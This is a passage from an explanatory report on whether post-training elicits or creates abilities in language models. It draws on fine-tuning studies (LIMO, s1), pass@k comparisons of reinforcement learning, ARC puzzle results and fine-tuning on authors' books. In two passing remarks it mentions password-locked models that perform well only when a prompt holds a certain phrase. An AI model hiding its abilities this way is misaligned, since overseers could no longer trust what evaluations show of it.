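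*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems with solutions for training, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. Training for *s1* took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU-hours to pre-train its much larger V3 model. In the table, MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

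| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 817 | 1,000 |
| Source of the solutions | People, DeepSeek-R1 and other models | Google's Gemini |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 16.5% → 57.1% | 26.7% → 50.0% |
| MATH500, before and after | 79.4% → 94.8% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| GPQA, before and after | 48.0% → 66.7% | 49.0% → 56.6% |

The two papers report starting AIME scores that differ by 10 points for the same model. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers to each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used the model's most probable answer. The test is so short that each problem is worth 3.3 points.

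Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's AIME score further, to 56.7 percent, with a method called budget forcing. When the model tries to stop reasoning, a program blocks the stop signal and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two *r*s in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it counted again and found three. Budget forcing involves no training, so the two extra AIME problems the model solved are a case of elicitation from the fine-tuned model.

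Both papers compare their AIME scores only with those of other models, so we can't tell from them whether either model passed a human baseline. On GPQA, neither model reached the 69.7 percent scored by experts with doctorates in the relevant subjects, even with budget forcing (59.6 percent for s1). The clearest case of passing a human baseline is on MATH. Before fine-tuning, the model already outscored four of the six students tested by Hendrycks and colleagues, and fine-tuning took it past the other two, who scored about 90 percent.

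### Who wrote the solutions

Ye and colleagues believe that their training brought out an ability the model already had. They hypothesize that a model that has learned enough mathematics in pre-training needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* draws the same conclusion from s1.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the s1 training set to be correct, so the model trained on them probably didn't learn much reliable mathematics from them. It more plausibly learned habits such as reasoning at length and checking intermediate results. LIMO's improvement also extended well beyond its training problems. Its training set contained no problems in Chinese, yet the model's score on a Chinese graduate entrance exam rose from 48.2 to 73.4 percent.

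The style of the solutions mattered more than their number. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 solutions from an existing collection, its AIME score fell to 6.5 percent. In another experiment, they fine-tuned on solutions of varying quality to the same 500 problems. Models trained on the most careful and best-organised solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the most abbreviated ones.

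The word "elicit" is still doubtful, because stronger models wrote many of the solutions. Transferring a stronger model's behaviour in this way is called distillation. Gemini, which wrote the s1 solutions, scored 60.0 percent on AIME when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it, and s1 nearly matched it. A later version, s1.1, learned from DeepSeek-R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). LIMO's solutions came from a mixture of sources, including the base model, but Ye and colleagues also reached 51.5 percent on AIME using only R1's solutions to 500 past AIME problems.

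The selection of problems adds to the doubt. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the problems that the base model could already solve, and Ye and colleagues kept only problems that even R1 did not solve reliably. The base model was therefore imitating successful, or at least expert-looking, reasoning on problems that it tended to fail.

Li and Liu explain why this matters. Fine-tuning on demonstrations pushes the model towards each answer according to the ratio

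p_demo(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

where p_demo is the answer's probability among the demonstrations and p₀ is its probability under the base model. If the base model sometimes reasons like the demonstrations, the ratio is moderate and training makes an existing behaviour more common. As p₀ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and it stops making sense to say that training amplified something the model already did.

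The number of examples also understates how much the model could have learned from them. Ye and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per example, so their 817 examples could hold as many as 13 million tokens, whereas the 1,000 examples in LIMA held about 750,000. That much text is plenty to teach a general habit, but far too little to teach secondary-school mathematics from scratch.

Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples. Its pre-training had included less mathematical text, and of lower quality, and it scored only 10.0 percent on AIME. The examples were not enough on their own, so the newer model's earlier training must have supplied something essential. The result doesn't show whether that was the reasoning itself or only the knowledge that made the reasoning easy to learn.

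Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled the base model up to 64 times per question and took a majority vote, but the base model still did not match s1. However, it may have found many correct solutions that were outvoted, and pass@k would count them.

### Sampling the base model more often

Reinforcement learning is easier to interpret because it usually involves no teacher. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether this training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

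"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In the main mathematics experiments, that training used problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct final answers. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better on every test. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when each had 128 attempts per problem.

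Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes correct solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They found that the base models already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, by contrast, could extend a model's range. This counts against the claim that LIMO and s1 merely elicited reasoning, though the distilled models that developers usually release learned from far more examples, about 800,000 in DeepSeek's case.

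Zhang, Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, before and after training it with reinforcement learning.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
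| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The base model did about as well with four attempts as the trained model did with one, and slightly better with 16 attempts than the trained model did with four. By this measure, reinforcement learning cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of about four.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if the user can't tell which of the sampled answers is right, whereas majority voting selects an answer without the user having to know. Averaged over the four years of problems, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's score from 10.0 to 16.7 percent without any training. The trained model scored 19.3 percent with a single answer in the same run. Voting with the base model therefore achieved much of the improvement that training did, although voting also raised the trained model's score to 25.8 percent.

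### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model may give the right number by accident, as Minerva sometimes did. An AIME answer has only 1,000 possible values, so a program guessing at random would get 23 percent of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues answered this objection by reading the solutions. For each model, they took the GSM8K problems it had solved, but in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, and read every solution that reached the right answer. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. On AIME, it had solved 7, of which one was too ambiguous to judge and 5 of the other 6 had a sound solution. For the trained models, the figures were 23 out of 25 and 4 out of 6.

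The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible by luck.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the overall finding as luck, but they cover few competition problems. Guessing may also slightly favour the base model when there are many attempts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, while the trained model gave 8.0. More varied answers are more likely to include the right one by accident, so the exact number of attempts at which the two scores meet is uncertain.

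### How many attempts should count

Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability 0.0001 on each attempt. A correct answer will appear in about 2.5 percent of batches of 256 attempts, 10 percent of batches of 1,000 and 63 percent of batches of 10,000. A tester who stops at 256 will almost certainly record that the model can't solve the problem, while one who makes 10,000 attempts will probably record that it can. If fine-tuning then makes the model solve the problem reliably, the first tester will say it created the ability, and the second will say it brought out one the model already had.

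Li and Liu's accessible support depends on the budget in the same way. They say behaviour that appears only in large samples lies in the model's "tail", and they count making such behaviour common as elicitation.

Their reweighting formula shows how abrupt the change can be. In terms of the odds of a correct answer a against a wrong answer b, it becomes

log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

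where q is the probability after training and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. A rare correct answer overtakes a common wrong one once the reward term outweighs its initial disadvantage.

With a starting probability of 0.0001, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 9,999, and their natural logarithm is about −9.2. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 higher than for a wrong one and β is 0.1, training adds 10 to this logarithm, raising it to about 0.8. The odds are then about 2.2 to 1, and the final probability is about 0.69. The table gives the results for other values of β.

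| Penalty β | Added to the log odds | Final probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.12 | 8.3 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 69% |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 96% |

Lowering the penalty from 0.20 to 0.10 turns a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. The base model is the same in every row, so a sudden jump in the score is not evidence that training created a new ability.

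The formula describes the best possible outcome under the penalty, but that outcome can be hard to reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 0.0001, only about one in 1,250 groups of 8 attempts contains a correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore improves the model mainly on problems it can already solve fairly often, which helps explain why the base models caught up in the pass@k experiments.

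### Better steps make longer chains possible

Training can get around this obstacle by improving the parts of a solution separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way. If a problem requires several steps and the model's errors are independent, the model's chance of solving it is the product of its chances at each step. A model that gets each of five steps right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success rate at each step to 70 percent, it solves the problem about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵).

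To test this, the team invented four symbolic systems based on coded navigation, cipher rotors, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube. In the rotor system, for example, each letter stands for a number, and combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 single-operation problems. They tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

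Wang and colleagues focused on the problems that a base model had failed in all of 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 percent of these at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60 percent on the newly solved ones. The training had never rewarded a complete chain, so the models had generalised from short problems to longer ones. This result complements Qu's finding that reinforcement learning fails when a model can do the steps but never completes a whole problem. Here, they rewarded the steps themselves, where successes were common enough to learn from.

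Whether the result counts as creation again depends on the number of attempts. In the team's illustration, the base model would complete the chain about once in 410 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one success. Failing 128 times shows only that the success rate is probably below about 2.3 percent. The case for creation gets stronger as the chains get longer. With ten steps, the same improvement would take the model from one success in about 170,000 attempts to one in 35. Few people would call one success in 170,000 attempts a practical ability.

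This result is consistent with the reweighting formula. Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty for departing from the base model, so the formula did not limit how far the model could move. Their training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some of the single operations they had previously mastered.

### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to extend a model's range more directly. They first sampled the model 256 times on each training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. A teacher model then wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a wider selection of problems. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models.

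Before training, the five models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After training, they solved 226 of these at least once. The average pass@256 score rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the range of problems the models could solve had expanded.

Every cycle also included the teacher's solutions, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone can do this. The teacher supplied very few solutions, but a teacher can introduce a method the model would never have found, so the study leaves open the same question as LIMO and s1.

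Chance also accounts for some of the 226 problems. After 256 failures, a model's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If it were 0.5 percent, the model would fail all 256 attempts 28 percent of the time and might well succeed when tested again. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, from 538 to 350, so the trained models must have failed 38 that the base models had solved. One would expect changes in both directions if some of these problems were close to the limit.

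Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3 percent of MATH500 with one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0 percent for the base version of that model. If the test cut off long answers, or if the grading program could not read some answers, part of the later improvement could have come from changes in length or format. The study by Cai and colleagues is good evidence that a small amount of teaching combined with reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, but weaker evidence that the base model could not have produced the solutions.

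### A few decisions in each solution

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues investigated which parts of a solution reinforcement learning had improved. They had the base model write the solution and, at each position, compared its most probable token with the trained model's. When the two tokens differed, at about 4 percent of positions, the program inserted the trained model's token. Otherwise, the base model continued as usual.

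Inserting tokens to steer the base model raised its AIME score from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. With this steering, the base model can evidently carry out nearly all of a solution itself. The steering was still substantial, since roughly 250 of the 6,200 or so tokens in an average solution were inserted.

The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its score to 13.2 percent. One fixed word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain came from eliciting an ability the base model already had. The password-locked models similarly performed well only when the prompt contained the right phrase.

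Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the rest so simply. Rules that forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points lowered its score to 4.5 percent, probably because they interrupted reasoning that was going well. Making the base model favour its own most probable solutions did not consistently improve its AIME score. When the program started with the same opening word and then inserted the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7 percent. The trained model had learned something about what to choose at particular points, and most of those choices involved ordinary words rather than visible signs of reflection.

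This knowledge could be new even though the base model generates most of the text. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.6 percent for the base model and 61.4 percent for the trained one. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could not reach. Elicitation remains the better explanation of this model's gain on a single attempt, since the base model solved about as many problems as the trained one with 256 attempts. Larger training runs might produce a different result, and developers are using more compute for post-training.

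## ARC puzzles: training on examples of the test itself

Many tests of language models come with a training set, so developers can train a model on questions like those it will face. In early 2021, models fine-tuned on the training sets of SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of English comprehension, scored above its human baseline. They may have learned shortcuts as well as comprehension. Researchers who built tests to expose such shortcuts found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another often relied on words the two sentences shared. Such a model might conclude from "The judge thanked the lawyer" that the lawyer thanked the judge. High scores on the original tests could therefore overstate how well the models understood language.

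François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a test on which practice would help less. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Even so, several systems trained on ARC puzzles have matched or beaten average people, and it is unclear how much of their skill came from that training.

### The puzzles and the human baseline

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to complete one more pair. Language models usually receive the colours as digits. In this invented puzzle, 0 is an empty square and a slash marks the end of a row.

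| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 0 5 |
| Example 2 | 0 7 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 7 0 |
| Question | 0 4 0 / 6 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The coloured squares fall to the bottom, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 6 4 0. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and a single wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. Solvers normally get two attempts.

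The original version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles and 400 harder public evaluation puzzles. It also has a semi-private set of 100 puzzles, which the organisers keep off the internet and use for official scores.

The human baseline comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 people recruited online, most of them on five randomly chosen puzzles. On the evaluation puzzles, people averaged 47.8 percent with one attempt, 60.2 percent with two and 64.2 percent with three. About a quarter of the participants in that part of the study dropped out before finishing, so the two-attempt average could be anywhere from 52.4 to 65.4 percent, depending on how they would have done on their remaining puzzles.

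Comparisons with AI often also list a "best human" score of about 98 percent. This is the share of evaluation puzzles solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each puzzle, and no individual achieved it.

### Two versions of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the official tests, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview version solved 75.7 percent of the semi-private puzzles when it sampled 6 answers to each, and 87.5 percent when it sampled 1,024. ARC Prize gives a score of 5 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

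The preview also scored 82.8 percent on the public evaluation puzzles with the smaller number of samples and 91.5 percent with the larger. LeGris and colleagues tested people on the same puzzles, so these scores can be compared directly with people's 60.2 percent. The preview clearly did better, although its developers could have unintentionally trained it on public puzzles.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75 percent of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. This was allowed, and the puzzles in the official test had different rules to discover. But OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had fine-tuned the model separately on ARC or included the puzzles in a much larger training run. They also can't calculate a compute fraction.

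The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its score on the semi-private puzzles as 41 percent at the low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. OpenAI said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC. It is tempting to conclude that the 300 puzzles were worth the 23 points between 53 and 75.7 percent, but several other things had changed:

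- The released o3 was a different model from the preview.
- It could process images, whereas the preview handled only text.
- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.
- It had less computation available for each answer.

Computation could explain a large part of the gap. The preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at its cheaper setting and 57 million at its more expensive one, and the extra sampling raised its score by nearly 12 points without any further training. ARC Prize later estimated that the two settings cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. The released o3 cost $2.52 per puzzle at its medium setting, on a harder version of the test. The prices aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the preview used far more computation than the released model.

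The score of 53 percent is slightly uncertain because the released model returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked these wrong. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 puzzles. It got 82 percent of those right, but they were probably easier than average, so ARC Prize did not count the result.

To measure the effect of the training puzzles, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the puzzles and one without, and give them the same amount of computation at test time. When ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version of the preview without ARC training. The released o3 is a poor substitute for that version, and it had probably seen some ARC material online. But its score shows that a model can solve about half of the semi-private puzzles without direct training on ARC.

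### Training on the puzzle being solved

A developer can also train a model on the examples in the puzzle it has to solve, a method called test-time training. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* lists this among the strategies of the winning programs in ARC Prize's 2024 competition. The method is fair because the examples are part of the question and the answer stays hidden.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the method to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. If a puzzle has three examples, their program hides the output of one and has the model predict it from the other two. Repeating this for each of the other examples gives three exercises with known answers.

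The program then makes variants of the exercises by rotating or flipping the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the examples. In the invented puzzle above, turning every grid upside down would make the squares rise instead of fall, but the examples would still all follow one rule, so the model could still learn from them. The team limited each puzzle to 250 exercises.

Next, the program trains a low-rank adapter on the exercises, going through them twice. The adapted model answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real question. The program turns these answers back to the original orientation, holds a vote, and submits the two with the most votes. It then discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle with the original model. Each puzzle took about seven minutes on one GPU.

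The method raised the model's score on the public evaluation set from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. Some of that gain may come from voting rather than training. Akyürek and colleagues also applied the method to another team's fine-tuned model, which then scored 53.0 percent. Combining that model with a system that writes a program for each puzzle raised the score to 61.9 percent according to the paper's text, or 62.8 percent according to its results table.

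Only the combined system passed the average human score of 60.2 percent, and its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in that average. The system scored 47.5 percent on the semi-private puzzles, for which LeGris and colleagues have no human score. The o3 preview also did worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. The semi-private puzzles may be harder, or the systems may have benefited from earlier exposure to the public set.

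Test-time training gives the model almost no new information. The version that scored 18.3 percent already had the puzzle's examples in its prompt. The training mainly adds the engineers' knowledge that a rotated or recoloured puzzle still has a consistent rule. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 29 of 80 puzzles, while a version without such puzzle variants solved 13.

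This looks like elicitation if we judge by how little information the training added. But a puzzle's rule is usually short, and a short rule can take few bits to teach even when it is new to the model, as with the bank's limit on transfers. The training also seems to have taught the rules of individual puzzles more than a general skill, since a single adapter trained on all the puzzles solved seven fewer than separate adapters did. Sampling the model hundreds of times without the adapter would help show whether it could already find the right answers.

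The model's starting score of 18.3 percent reflected earlier fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues had fine-tuned all of its parameters on artificial ARC puzzles, some made with programs written by GPT-4, for up to 16,000 steps of 32 examples each. The adapter was therefore a small addition to a model already trained extensively on similar puzzles.

Test-time training also helped without this preparation, although the gain was smaller. It raised a Llama 3.1 model's average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, from 50.5 to 57.8 percent. The largest gain was in matching brackets, a task with a clear pattern. The score for evaluating logical expressions, which requires several steps, fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent.

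### Small models with no pre-training

Several teams have trained small networks on ARC from random starting settings, without any general text or images. These networks serve as a from-scratch control, although their designs differ from those of Llama and o3. The table gives public evaluation scores for ARC-AGI-1 and scores for its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, as listed by Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*

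| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision ARC | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Vision ARC, two networks combined | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% |

The first two models repeatedly revise a draft answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes training on 1,000 examples. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design to a single two-layer network and got a higher score. Hu and colleagues' model, Vision ARC, treats each grid as a picture. They trained it on the 400 training puzzles, plus 1,000 computer-generated examples of each, and then used test-time training on every evaluation puzzle.

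Vision ARC's combined score matches the human average, so a network can evidently learn to solve these puzzles at that level from ARC data. A similar score from a language model trained on ARC is therefore not evidence that the ability was latent after pre-training. The untrained copy of Olmo3-7B, by contrast, learned almost nothing from the GSM8K training data.

The designers of these small models also built in some knowledge. Hu and colleagues designed Vision ARC to track positions in two dimensions and trained it to treat a shape as the same when its position or size changed. These and related choices together added 27.7 points. A language model isn't designed this way, so it might need its pre-training to learn from the same puzzles, or it might solve them differently.

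The small models' training data includes the examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize's researchers separated these examples from the rest of the data by removing the 400 training puzzles and 160 puzzles from a related collection. This left the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with only the evaluation puzzles' own examples. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) made a similar comparison with two of the other models in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*.

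| Model | Experiment | With practice on other puzzles | With the test puzzles' own examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC Prize | 41% | 31% |
| Vision ARC | Hu and colleagues | 54.5% | 26.4% |
| Vision ARC | Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck | 40.0% | 35.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck | 37.5% | 19.6% |

Practice on other puzzles helped in every case, but by very different amounts. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out the computer-generated examples, which probably explains why Vision ARC benefited less from practice in their experiment. They also trained it on each test puzzle up to 20 times as much as usual. More of this training raised the score in all their comparisons. They report the best result from several settings, each run once, so small differences may be due to chance.

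The Hierarchical Reasoning Model could still learn from one evaluation puzzle how to solve another, because ARC Prize trained it on all 400 together. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, is a cleaner control because it starts from scratch on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. According to ARC Prize's 2025 review, CompressARC solves 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles. Its ability to solve them must come from their examples and from the design of the network and its training method.

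Much of what these models learn is specific to individual puzzles. To answer a puzzle, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model receives only the input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples, so it must have stored the rule in its weights during training. It can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training data. Training therefore creates hundreds of narrow abilities, along with whatever general skill makes them easier to learn.

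ARC Prize also retrained this model on the examples in the semi-private puzzles, and it scored 32 percent. The method therefore works on puzzles its inventors had never seen, though less well than on the public set.

On the same public puzzles, the o3 preview scored 82.8 percent at its lower-compute setting, about 22 points above the best of the small models. The difference may come from pre-training, reinforcement learning or computation at test time. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning to find one that fits the examples. If so, part of its ability depends on searching during the test and would not show in a single quick answer.

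### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles often combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. It is a test of generalisation because a model that had learned a general way to solve ARC puzzles should be able to use it on the new ones.

On the new puzzles, the released o3 scored 1.9 percent at the low setting and 2.9 percent at medium, compared with 41 and 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1. People average about 60 percent on the new puzzles, much the same as on the older evaluation set. o3's skill on ARC-AGI-1 therefore carried over far less well than human skill did.

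ARC Prize ran the test on the version of o3 that OpenAI had not trained directly on ARC, so the result does not show that training on ARC had given o3 a narrow skill. In December 2024, ARC Prize had predicted from early results that the preview might score under 30 percent on the new puzzles, even with a great deal of computation.

A score near zero also does not show that the model lacked the necessary skills. A model can apply each rule fairly well and still rarely combine several without a mistake, as with the chained problems that Wang and colleagues used. The small models trained from scratch did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 too, so a steep drop in score does not distinguish a language model from a network that learned everything from ARC.

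Later models did far better. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent by itself and 54 percent with software from the company Poetiq that has the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. The software does not retrain the model, so the 23-point gain is a case of elicitation. Much later models have passed 90 percent, so the score of about 3 percent is evidence only about o3.

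The higher scores are also hard to interpret. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 grids of digits in prompts that didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It believes such exposure helps recent models on both versions of the test because the public puzzles are so similar to the hidden official ones. It could not say how much the exposure helps, or whether developers included the material deliberately.

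## Literary imitation: fine-tuning on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and trained writers imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's books, at a median cost of $81, the experts preferred the AI imitations. The low cost of this reversal suggests that the model could already write well, but whole books also contain a lot for a model to learn.

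### The writing task

The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf. For the human baseline, they recruited 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, paid them $75 per excerpt and set no time limit.

The task was to describe a scene from one of the author's books in that author's style, in up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the scene. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. With three writers and three models for each author, this produced 150 pairs of human and AI excerpts.

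The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors from the list. They split the author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to write the passage from the description. They left the passage that the writers and models had to imitate out of the training data. Each tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three excerpts written by humans.

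Readers compared the excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated people, recruited online, served as general readers.

### The reversal

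Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3. Here the ratio is the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they choose the human one. A value above 1 favours the AI. Readers had to choose one excerpt from each pair, so if p is the probability that they choose the AI's,

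odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

Because of the squaring, an odds ratio makes a preference look larger than it is. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 74 percent of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human one. The table gives the odds ratios with the approximate percentages calculated from the formula.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
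|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29% chose AI) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The experts clearly preferred the tuned model on style, but only modestly on quality. The 95 percent confidence interval for their quality judgements runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or about 52 to 63 percent of choices. General readers already preferred the prompted models' writing to the human writing on quality, although they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Fine-tuning therefore took the AI past the human baseline on quality only in the experts' judgement.

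### Two books or twenty-two

The cost per author ranged from $25 to $276, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. At the $25 per million tokens that the researchers assumed for fine-tuning, the median cost of $81 pays for about 3 million tokens. OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on, but DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on about 5 million times as many tokens. Training on 3 million tokens could not have taught a model to write English prose, but it might have been enough to teach one author's habits to a model that could already write.

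Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount of an author's text used for tuning and readers' preferences, though one model was tuned on two books by Tony Tulathimutte and another on 22 by Haruki Murakami. More books should have helped if the models had been learning each style from scratch.

This evidence for elicitation is weaker than it looks. The researchers made one training pass through the books of Murakami and three other authors with a lot of text, but three passes through everyone else's, which narrowed the differences in the amount of training. Each author's result also depends on a single AI excerpt, so one lucky or unlucky sample could hide a real trend. Even two books contain 100,000 words or more, and the benefit of extra text may have levelled off by then. One worked solution was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, so a comparable test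 here would fine-tune GPT-4o on 5 or 50 passages and see whether experts still preferred its writing.

### Habits from chat training

The experts' explanations of their choices suggest that fine-tuning may have removed clichés and overwrought imagery. In one scene, a man writes an email to tell his family, friends and colleagues that he is gay. Prompted GPT-4o compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked noodle, then ended by explaining the point of the story. All three experts who compared this version with a human one for quality preferred the human one and complained of clichés and overwrought imagery in the other. Three experts also compared the same human version with the tuned model's version. All three preferred the tuned model's version, and most praised its narrative voice.

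Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the untuned model's "robovoice", which they describe as safe and polite, to post-training. If they are right, GPT-4o learned many literary voices in pre-training, and OpenAI's later chat training hid them behind a single bland one. Fine-tuning on fiction would then have brought out an ability the model already had.

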